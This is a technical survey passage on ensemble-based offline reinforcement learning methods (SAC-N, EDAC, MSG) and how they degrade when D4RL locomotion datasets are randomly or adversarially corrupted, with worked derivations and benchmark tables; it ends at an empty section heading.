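# Ensemble-uncertainty methods for offline reinforcement learning on corrupted data

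## Learning from a fixed dataset, and what corruption changes

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed collection of past experience, without trying anything out while it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, acting, collecting rewards and adjusting its behaviour. Trial and error is expensive on a robot and dangerous on a road or in a hospital, but these settings often have large logs of earlier decisions. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the hope of turning large datasets into decision-making engines, much as supervised learning turned them into image classifiers.

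One successful family of offline methods trains many value estimators and lowers its value estimate for any action on which they disagree. The best-known of these methods, SAC-N, EDAC and MSG, do well on clean data but often lose most of their performance when a person or a faulty sensor has altered part of the dataset. Two other methods address this problem by using uncertainty differently. Uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG) gives suspect records less weight during training. TRACER uses variational Bayesian inference, a way of approximating probability distributions, to estimate a distribution of values for each action.

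### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and speeds, the action is a set of torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one received now.

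An offline learner has only a list of transitions from this process, each consisting of a state, action, reward and next state. The policy that produced the transitions is called the behaviour policy, and the learner may have no information about it.

Most methods work through a Q-function, the expected total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It obeys a recursion:

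$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

A critic is a neural network that estimates this function. Training moves its output $Q(s,a)$ towards a bootstrapped target,

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ and $s'$ come from the record and $a'$ is the action the current policy picks in $s'$. The word "bootstrapped" refers to the fact that the target contains one of the critic's own estimates. In a problem small enough to store one value per state and action, repeating the update converges to the true Q-function. With false records it converges just as well, to the Q-function of a world that does not exist.

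A small example shows how far the error from one corrupted entry can spread. Three states, A, B and C, form a chain, with one action in each. Moving from A to B or from B to C gives no reward, moving out of C gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| State | True value | Every record at C shows −10 | 3 records in 10 at C show −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | −10 | 4 |
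| B | 9 | −9 | 3.6 |
| A | 8.1 | −8.1 | 3.24 |

The records at A and B are accurate in every column. In the second case, the error of 20 at C becomes 18 at B and 16.2 at A, because each state's target depends on the value of the next state. The last column follows from the squared-error loss, which is minimized by the mean of conflicting targets: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A false next state spreads in the same way. If the records at B listed a dead end worth 0 as the next state instead of C, the values of both B and A would fall to 0 even though every reward was correct. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, whose corruption tests other researchers have since adopted. At that value, an error still has 37% of its original size a hundred steps back along the chain.

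### Actions the dataset lacks

Offline learning is difficult even when the data is uncorrupted. The action $a'$ in the target comes from the policy being trained, and the dataset may rarely or never include that action in the next state. If so, $a'$ is an out-of-distribution action, and the critic has to extrapolate its value.

Training pushes the policy towards whichever action has the highest estimate, so extrapolation errors do not average out. Suppose five untried actions are each worth 10 and the critic estimates them at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The estimates are right on average, but the policy picks the fifth action, and 13 goes into the target for the previous state. An online agent would try the action, receive 10 and correct the estimate. Levine and colleagues explain that an offline agent cannot make this correction, so the errors accumulate with each round of training. They add that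 only unfamiliar actions cause this problem during training, because every state used in a target comes from the dataset. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the trained agent acts.

Better data alone does not prevent Q-value errors. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL* that strong algorithms built for online use can produce diverging Q-values when they train on an expert's trajectories, which show little besides what the expert did. Double Q-learning and slowly updated target networks, which help stabilise online learning, reduce the overestimation only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

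So offline methods need their own defence. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several, including constraints that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, deliberately low value estimates, and penalties on actions for which an ensemble of learned environment models makes conflicting predictions. SAC-N, EDAC and MSG use ensembles of critics instead of environment models. A drawback of constraining the policy is that if the behaviour policy was mediocre, every policy close to it may be mediocre too.

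Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never evaluates an unseen action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, first train a state value $V(s)$ on the recorded actions with an asymmetric squared loss, which weights errors by $\tau$ where $Q(s,a)$ lies above $V(s)$ and by $1-\tau$ where it lies below. With $\tau$ at 0.7, $V(s)$ lies above the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. They then train the critic towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains no $a'$. Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, each with weight $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$, where $Q - V$ is the action's estimated advantage over what is usual in that state. With $\beta$ at 3, an action with advantage 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5 and one with advantage −0.5 gets about 0.22, a twentyfold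 gap; with $\beta$ at 0 the method is plain imitation, or behaviour cloning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this that offline learning can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions. The design also suits corrupted data, because a bad critic can make the policy copy the wrong records but cannot steer it towards an action that appears nowhere in the data. TRACER takes its policy training from IQL.

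### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ensemble methods evaluate unseen actions, so they need a measure of how unreliable each evaluation is. Machine learning distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an introduction to them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data reduces. These terms can be confusing. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use them, traces part of the confusion to the word "model" and notes that in machine learning epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training.

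A single critic estimates an action's value without indicating how uncertain the estimate is. Training several critics from different random starting weights gives a measure of uncertainty, the standard deviation of their estimates, known as the ensemble disagreement. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then after a thousand records of it all the critics will estimate a value near 0.5, so disagreement is small even though the next reward is still unpredictable. For an action with no records, the data does not constrain the critics' estimates, and each critic extrapolates from its own starting weights, so disagreement is large. Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of aleatoric uncertainty but a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind needed to defend against out-of-distribution actions.

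Corruption fits neither category well. A transition with a false reward is not missing from the dataset, and the falsehood is not part of the environment's own randomness. In the small example above, with enough records at C, every critic would agree on 4. Yang, Zhong and colleagues nevertheless report more uncertainty on attacked records than on clean ones. They stress that their own method penalises uncertain transitions inside the dataset, where conventional offline methods penalise unseen actions. The TRACER paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty inherent in the data or environment, and aims at the latter. (The two lead authors are different people who share the name Rui Yang.)

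### The benchmark

Nearly all the evidence comes from three simulated locomotion tasks in D4RL, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d is a pair of legs, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a long body. The goal in each task is to run as fast as possible without falling (*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and episodes last at most 1,000 steps. D4RL pairs a fixed dataset for training with a simulator for evaluation.

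Several datasets exist for each robot. The "medium" data comes from an agent trained partway with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm. "Medium-expert" mixes such data with expert runs. "Medium-replay" contains everything an agent stored while training to the medium level, including its clumsy early attempts. The corruption studies mostly use medium-replay, on the grounds that real logs also contain behaviour of mixed quality.

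Returns differ in size from robot to robot, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

An agent that acts at random scores 0, and an expert trained with SAC scores 100. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the random and expert returns as −20.27 and 3,234.3 for Hopper, 1.63 and 4,592.3 for Walker2d, and −280.18 and 12,135.0 for HalfCheetah. A Hopper agent with a return of 1,607 therefore scores 50, and a HalfCheetah agent with a return of 0 scores 2.3. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100.

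In the corruption studies, the agent trains on the altered dataset and then acts in the unaltered simulator. Yang and colleagues train for three million steps, run ten test episodes, and average over four random seeds, which is a small sample. Other studies train the agent on clean data and perturb its observations at test time, so their results do not carry over to corrupted training data.

Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment, of the kind found in financial markets or healthcare, among the real-world properties that D4RL does not explore in depth. With little natural noise in the benchmark, corrupted records should stand out more than they would in a hospital's logs, which probably helps any method that looks for them.

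### Corrupting the records

The corruption rate is the share of transitions that the experimenter alters, and the corruption scale sets the size of each alteration. The common setting is a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1. Yang, Zhong and colleagues describe their protocol for this setting as follows.

| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | Add noise to each dimension, uniform within ±1 standard deviation | Shift the state, within the same limits, to where a trained critic gives the recorded action its lowest value |
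| Action | Add noise in the same way | Shift the action, within the same limits, to where the critic's value is lowest |
| Reward | Replace it with a number drawn uniformly from −30 to 30 | Reverse its sign |
| Next state (dynamics) | Add noise in the same way | Shift it, within the same limits, to where the critic's value is lowest |

The random noise on states and actions is moderate, about half a standard deviation per dimension on average. The random rewards are much larger than the true ones. An expert that stays upright for a full episode earns about 3 per step in Hopper and 12 in HalfCheetah, while a false reward has an average size of 15. The range of false rewards was made this wide because offline methods had turned out to tolerate small random errors in reward.

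For the adversarial versions, the experimenters first train an EDAC agent on the clean data and average its critics. For each chosen transition, a search called projected gradient descent then takes 100 small steps towards lower value, clipping the result to the permitted range after every step. Rewards need no search because the attack only reverses their sign. The search uses the clean dataset and a good critic, whereas a faulty sensor corrupts data without either. Because the critic comes from EDAC, which is one of the methods under test, the attack may be biased towards EDAC's weak points.

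Corrupting each of a transition's four elements does a different kind of harm. A false reward or next state directly introduces an error into the bootstrapped target. A false state or action leaves the reward and next state correct but pairs them with a state or action that didn't produce them. State and dynamics corruption both alter a description of the robot's body, but they alter different copies of it. Each moment in a recorded run appears twice, as the next state of one transition and the state of the following one. Dynamics corruption alters only the first copy, and state corruption only the second.

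In principle, reward corruption at this rate is also milder than it looks. Random replacement shrinks the average recorded reward to 0.7 of its true value and sign reversal shrinks it to 0.4, but multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. With unlimited data, a critic that fits the mean would still rank policies correctly, so the damage has to come from noise in a finite dataset. This argument does not extend to dynamics corruption, because a shifted next state can change the target by any amount and in either direction.

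*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) still uses this protocol, corrupting 30% of D4RL data either randomly or adversarially. D4RL is no longer the only test bed. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses two tasks from the newer benchmark OGBench, one with a cube and one with a four-legged robot in a maze, and changes the data-collection rule so that 20%, 30% or 40% of actions are uniformly random.

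The hardest standard setting is simultaneous corruption, in which the experimenter makes four passes through the dataset, each time corrupting a different element in a new random 30% of transitions. A transition escapes all four passes with probability $0.7^4 = 0.2401$, so about 76% of transitions are corrupted, contrary to the assumption of any method that treats corrupted data as the exception. About 41% of transitions have one false element, 26% have two, 8% have three and just under 1% have four. In 51% of transitions, the reward or the next state is false, which makes the bootstrapped target false too.

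In the TRACER paper, Yang and colleagues also report the share of affected transitions at other rates: 34.4% at a rate of 0.1, 59.0% at 0.2, 87.0% at 0.4 and 93.8% at 0.5. Attacks with similar names in this literature can affect different shares of the data. The "mixed" attack in the earlier study by Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupts all four elements in the same way, but at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so it affects at most 59% of transitions. The "mixture" attack in the sharpness-aware paper leaves out the next state, so it affects about 66% of transitions at a rate of 0.3.

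## How SAC-N, EDAC and MSG turn disagreement into caution

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG date from 2021 and 2022 and were designed for clean data. All three are actor-critic methods, so training alternates between two steps. The critics move towards their bootstrapped targets, and then the policy (the "actor") moves towards actions with high critic values. Disagreement among the critics can lower the values used in either step or both.

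### SAC-N

Soft actor-critic, the online algorithm behind much of the D4RL data, has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. Two-critic ensembles have been standard in offline actor-critic methods for years, according to *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) raised the number of critics in soft actor-critic from two to N and changed nothing else.

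For each transition in a batch, the policy picks an action $a'$ in the recorded next state. A slowly updated copy of each critic, $\bar Q_j$, estimates the value of that action, and the lowest of the N estimates goes into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N}\bar Q_j(s',a') - \lambda\log\pi(a'|s')\Big]$$

Training then fits all N critics to this one number. It also shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of $\min_j Q_j(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, so both steps use the minimum. The logarithmic term is SAC's entropy bonus, which stops the policy from settling on a single action too early. The formulas below omit it.

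When the critics share the same targets, they hardly disagree about recorded actions, because the squared-error loss pulls them all to the same value. They still disagree about unrecorded actions.

An and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah's medium data with ten critics. They measured how far the minimum lay below the ensemble mean for recorded actions and for actions drawn uniformly at random. The random actions received a much larger penalty throughout training, and the gap widened as N grew. Random actions are an easy test, though, since most of them lie far from the dataset. The minimum works less well on the actions a policy is likely to exploit, which lie just outside the data.

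### The minimum as a lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound is an estimate's mean minus some multiple of its standard deviation. The ensemble minimum is roughly such a bound, and the case of two critics shows why. For any two numbers,

$$\min(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} - \frac{|x-y|}{2}.$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their difference is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and its average absolute size is $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Half of that is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so the expected minimum is $m - 0.56\sigma$. For N critics the same relation holds with a larger constant:

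$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big] = m - c_N\,\sigma$$

No simple exact formula gives $c_N$ for every N. An and colleagues approximate it as $\Phi^{-1}\big((N-\pi/8)/(N-\pi/4+1)\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web article, lists values from numerical integration for N up to 200. For N = 500, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.04.

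The last two columns of this table apply the constants to two invented actions. The critics' value estimates vary little for the first action (mean 90, standard deviation 2) and more for the second (mean 100, standard deviation 10).

| Critics (N) | $c_N$ | An and colleagues' approximation | Expected minimum, familiar action | Expected minimum, unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
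| 10 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 83.9 | 69.6 |

With two critics, the policy still prefers the action on which the critics' estimates disagree. With six, where $c_N$ first exceeds 1.25, it prefers the other action. The number of critics therefore sets the degree of pessimism, but adding critics is a computationally inefficient way to increase it. The constant never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows very slowly, and going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty.

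The relation is approximate because real estimates need not be normally distributed, but An and colleagues found that the penalty and the standard deviation were highly correlated during training. A more serious limit is that the standard deviation captures only errors that differ between critics. If every critic is wrong by the same amount, the mean is wrong but the disagreement is zero, so taking the minimum does not reduce the error.

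Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different objection, that SAC-N takes the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time has an average value of 5 under both critics, but SAC-N uses the lowest value for each action and gets 0. Chenreddy and Delage prove that SAC-N is the special case of their own method in which the set of plausible values is a box, with each action's range independent of the others. They also argue that ensembles often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

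### EDAC

SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics to learn stably on Hopper. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' action gradients. The action gradient $\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$ points in the direction in which a small change to the torques would raise critic $j$'s estimate fastest. On Hopper's medium data, policies did badly when the critics' gradients pointed in similar directions.

To see why, suppose the critics agree exactly at a recorded action $a$ and are close to linear around it. Moving a distance $k$ in direction $w$ changes critic $j$'s estimate by $k\langle w,\nabla_a Q_j\rangle$. The variance across the ensemble is then

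$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[Q_j(s,a+kw)\big] \approx k^2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The penalty therefore depends on the direction of travel. Take a robot with two torques, and let half of the critics have the gradient (0.6, 0.8) and the other half (−0.6, 0.8). They disagree about the first torque, so changing it brings a penalty. But every critic predicts that raising the second torque by 0.5 will add 0.4 to the value. The disagreement along that direction is zero, the minimum equals the mean, and the policy can follow the slope out of the dataset with nothing to hold it back.

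An and colleagues prove a general version. If the gradients have length 1 and the lowest cosine similarity between any two of them is $1-\epsilon$, there is a direction in which the variance is at most $k^2\epsilon\,(N-1)/(N|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of action dimensions. With 50 critics, three torques and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation in that direction is at most $0.18k$. Adding critics barely changes this bound. It only raises the constant that multiplies the small standard deviation, which helps explain why SAC-N needed so many critics.

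EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) keeps SAC-N's target and policy step and adds a term to the critics' loss:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\langle\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\rangle}{\|\nabla_a Q_i(s,a)\|\,\|\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\|}$$

This is the summed cosine similarity of the gradients at recorded actions, and minimising it makes the gradients point in more different directions. When $\eta = 0$, the method reduces to SAC-N. The sum over all pairs equals the squared length of the summed unit gradients minus N, so the computation grows only linearly with N.

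Ideally, An and colleagues would have the term raise the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance in the least penalised direction. Computing that at every step is slow, so they raise the sum of the eigenvalues instead. They argue that maximising the sum would spread the gradients evenly over all directions. An even spread does minimise the loss, but so do other arrangements. For example, if half of the critics' gradients point up along the first torque and half point down, the loss is at its minimum even though the critics don't disagree at all about the second torque. The case for EDAC therefore rests more on its results than on the derivation.

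On Hopper, EDAC used 50 critics where SAC-N used 200 or 500. On Walker2d, EDAC used 10 where SAC-N used 20, or 100 for the expert data. Both used 10 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper's medium data, an agent with 50 critics scored 7.3 without EDAC's extra term and 101.6 with the term's weight, $\eta$, set to 1.

An and colleagues tried a cruder approach on Walker2d's expert data, rewarding the critics directly for disagreeing, and it failed at every strength they tested. A weak reward made the values explode, while stronger ones raised disagreement on recorded actions nearly as much as on random ones. At the strongest setting, the critics' standard deviation was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. The agent's return was 368, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. The policy needs a contrast between familiar and unfamiliar actions, which EDAC provides by changing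 the critics' slopes while leaving their values at the recorded actions alone.

The extra term does not help on the data that the corruption studies mostly use. On Hopper's medium-replay data, 50 critics scored 100.9 without it and 101.0 with it, but the score fell to 20.6 with $\eta$ = 5. SAC-N already worked with five critics or fewer on the medium-replay datasets, probably because they contain many poor actions, which leave less of the space around the good ones empty.

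Larger training batches can also shrink the ensemble, as gradient diversity does. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that they cut the largest ensemble from 500 critics to 50 and matched EDAC's scores without an extra loss. Memory use did not fall: it was 5.4 gigabytes, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N. SAC-N may therefore have needed so many critics partly because of problems with optimisation.

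### MSG

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, objected to the shared target itself. Their method, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), gives critic $i$ a target that contains only its own estimate:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,\bar Q_i(s',a')$$

The critics use the same transitions but never see one another's values. Pessimism comes in when the policy improves, by maximising

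$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a) - \beta\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in IQL). Ghasemipour and colleagues mostly used 4 or 8, which is a heavy penalty. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, an ensemble minimum would need about 18,000 critics to lie four standard deviations below the mean on average.

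The MSG paper argues against shared targets because pessimism in one place can become optimism in another. Fitting a neural network to a lower target at one point also changes its estimates elsewhere, and may raise some of them. If a shared target is low because the critics disagree about some next action, fitting it can raise every critic's estimate of a different action, and that estimate then feeds into further targets.

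A theorem makes this precise for infinitely wide networks. Let the matrix $C$ describe how the targets at the recorded actions affect the estimates at the next actions, and let the vector $A$ hold the ensemble's standard deviation at each next action after a single fit. With shared targets of mean minus standard deviation, the total penalty is

$$(1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots)\,A.$$

Entries of $C$ can be negative, and so can the resulting penalty. Suppose two next actions have standard deviations 1 and 3, the discount factor is 0.5, and the only nonzero entry of $C$ is −1.5, for the effect of the second action on the first. The penalty for the first action is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 × 3 = −1.25, which is a bonus of 1.25. With independent targets, each critic's own errors first propagate back through the chain and the standard deviation is computed last, so the penalty cannot be negative. In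 this example, if the two errors are independent, the first action's penalty is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2.25^2} \approx 2.5$.

Ghasemipour and colleagues then looked for the effect in 1,000 small random problems with linear critics. In 221 of them, at least one next action received a bonus. Each problem had 25 transitions in a 60-dimensional space, so the result shows that the failure is possible but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice. The theorem also assumes a deterministic policy and a penalty of one standard deviation, whereas SAC-N takes a minimum.

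Results on a second toy problem were more mixed. An agent moves right along a line towards a reward, and the dataset has a gap in the middle. An ensemble should have low uncertainty to the right of the gap and high uncertainty to the left, where the agent must still cross states missing from the data. Independent targets produced this pattern, but shared targets gave a lower bound that was nearly as good. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks towards the limit that the theorem describes, even the independent critics stopped showing the pattern, and their disagreement became very small. The theorem identifies a real flaw in shared targets, but the networks it describes behave quite differently from those used in practice.

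MSG can add a term with weight $\alpha$ to the critics' loss, which lowers the value of the policy's own actions and raises the value of recorded ones. The term comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method at the time. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that it can be necessary when the dataset is narrow or when small deviations are harmful, as in Hopper and Walker2d. When $\alpha$ is above 0, MSG's critics also have some pessimism.

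### Results on clean data

An and colleagues tested SAC-N and EDAC on 18 locomotion datasets, six for each robot, with four random seeds. SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, compared with 73.7 for CQL, 49.9 for behaviour cloning and 16.2 for ordinary SAC with two critics. The medium-replay scores are the most useful reference point for the corruption experiments.

| Medium-replay data | Behaviour cloning | SAC (2 critics) | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
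|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37.6 | 0.8 | 45.3 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Hopper | 16.6 | 7.4 | 86.3 | 101.8 | 101.0 |
| Walker2d | 20.3 | −0.4 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 |

Extra networks alone did not produce the gain, since going from 2 critics to 100 lowered CQL's score on Hopper's medium data from 61.9 to 43.7. SAC-N was weak on very small datasets. With 5,000 transitions of a human moving a pen with a robotic hand, it scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for behaviour cloning and 52.1 for EDAC. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 21 seconds with SAC, 31 with EDAC, 38 with CQL and 44 with 500-critic SAC-N.

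On locomotion tasks, MSG performed about as well as CQL, and using 64 critics instead of 4 made no noticeable difference. Its advantage was in the "antmaze" tasks, where a four-legged robot must reach the far corner of a maze after training on recordings of wandering along other paths. The only reward is a 1 at the goal, so the learner has to join pieces of different recordings.

| Antmaze data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
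|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched MSG to shared targets, a two-line code change, it failed completely on these mazes, whether the target was a minimum or a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This is much better evidence for independent targets than the toy problems are. Training with 64 separate critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less compute, but they were unreliable on the mazes.

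The two papers seem to conflict on locomotion. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared minimum matched MSG with 4 critics but did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64, whereas SAC-N performs well with large ensembles. An and colleagues' results may explain part of this, since 50 critics without the diversity term also failed on Hopper's medium and expert data. They also chose N separately for each robot.

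That kind of tuning makes these scores hard to compare. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that the settings in many offline RL papers come from testing agents in the simulator, which a truly offline learner could not do, and that the amount of tuning varies from paper to paper. They add that a method with different settings for each task is in effect a different method each time. By that standard, SAC-N with 10 critics on HalfCheetah and SAC-N with 500 on Hopper are two methods. The scores are best read as what each design could reach with favourable settings.

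Later work has kept the pessimism but mostly dropped the very large ensembles. In *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method with a lower-confidence-bound critic stops improving beyond a modest number of critics. Later methods also still use the shared pessimistic target, despite the criticism of it. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses ten critics and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement inside the target, though it sets the multiple to zero for its humanoid maze tasks. *UNIQ* (2026) does much the same with a state value instead of a Q-function.

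### Where the pessimism enters

Yang and colleagues, whose corruption tests found sharp drops in performance for both EDAC and MSG, correctly describe both methods as estimating a lower confidence bound. However, the two methods apply the bound in different places.

| Method | Target for critic $i$ | What the policy maximises |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-N and EDAC | $r + \gamma\min_j \bar Q_j(s',a')$ | $\min_j Q_j(s,a)$ |
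| MSG | $r + \gamma\,\bar Q_i(s',a')$ | $\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a) - \beta\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a)$ |

Consider a transition with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and two critics that value the next action at 80 and 120. In SAC-N, both critics get the target 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. Once they have fitted it, they agree about the recorded action, and their earlier disagreement has only lowered its estimated value. In MSG, the critics get separate targets of 80.2 and 119.8. After fitting them, the critics still disagree about the recorded action, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 19.8, and this disagreement carries into the targets for the preceding transition.

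In SAC-N and EDAC the penalty also accumulates, because every target includes a new penalty. If ten critics had a standard deviation of 1 at every next action, each target would fall by about 1.5, and over a long run the values would settle about 152 lower than without the penalty. MSG without its optional term does not change the average value and subtracts a penalty only when the policy chooses an action. Its critics' disagreement about a recorded transition therefore reflects uncertainty about everything that follows it. In SAC-N and EDAC, that disagreement reflects little more than how closely each critic has fitted the shared target.

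## How much these methods lose on corrupted data, and why

SAC-N, EDAC and MSG score far above behaviour cloning on clean data, but they lose most of that advantage when the data is corrupted. Yang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the medium-replay transitions at scale 1, one element at a time, and averaged the results over three robots and four seeds. EDAC lost 68.5% of its clean score under random corruption and 71.2% under adversarial corruption, while MSG lost 61.5% and 69.9%. Behaviour cloning lost 0.4% and 13.4%. Under random corruption, behaviour cloning averaged 23.7 and EDAC 23.5, although EDAC scores more than three times as high on clean data.

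MSG's smaller percentage losses do not make it more robust than EDAC, because it started from a lower score and also finished lower. The reported losses imply clean averages of about 75 for EDAC and about 45 for MSG. Under random corruption, EDAC scored 23.5 and MSG 17.0. Under adversarial corruption, EDAC scored 21.7 and MSG 13.7.

### Losses by corrupted element

These averages mix near-total failures with cases in which corruption hardly mattered. The table gives the normalised scores behind them.

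| Corrupted element | Attack | EDAC, HalfCheetah | EDAC, Walker2d | EDAC, Hopper | MSG, HalfCheetah | MSG, Walker2d | MSG, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Random | 2.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 6.9 |
| State | Adversarial | 1.1 | 0.0 | 36.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 16.0 |
| Action | Random | 47.4 | 83.2 | 100.8 | 52.0 | 25.3 | 37.6 |
| Action | Adversarial | 32.7 | 41.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 23.0 |
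| Reward | Random | 38.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.9 |
| Reward | Adversarial | 40.3 | 57.3 | 21.2 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| Next state | Random | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| Next state | Adversarial | −1.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Random noise in the states or next states reduced EDAC's score to about zero on every robot. Random noise in the actions lowered its scores very little on two of them. It scored 100.8 on Hopper and 83.2 on Walker2d, compared with the 101.0 and 87.1 that An and colleagues reported on clean data. MSG also scored highest with corrupted actions and lowest with corrupted states and next states, but the gap was smaller.

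Adversarial corruption usually lowers scores more than random corruption, but not always. Reversing the sign of rewards harmed EDAC less than replacing them with random numbers, especially on Walker2d, where EDAC scored 57.3 with reversed rewards and 4.3 with random ones. The standard deviation with reversed rewards was 33.2 over four seeds, so some agents learned to walk well and others did not.

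The methods start to fail at corruption rates well below 0.3. On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues found EDAC and MSG highly sensitive to random corruption of a tenth of the states, rewards or next states. Better data did not help. On the medium-expert datasets, where half the data comes from an expert, EDAC averaged 19.4 and MSG 7.6 under random corruption, compared with 69.3 for behaviour cloning.

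EDAC also scored 0.0 in all 16 tests on the antmaze tasks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of corruption. Ghasemipour and colleagues had found that ensembles with shared pessimistic targets fail on these mazes even when the data is clean. Yang and colleagues did not test MSG on these tasks. MSG does well on the clean mazes, so its scores could have shown a drop caused by corruption.

### SAC-N on false rewards and next states

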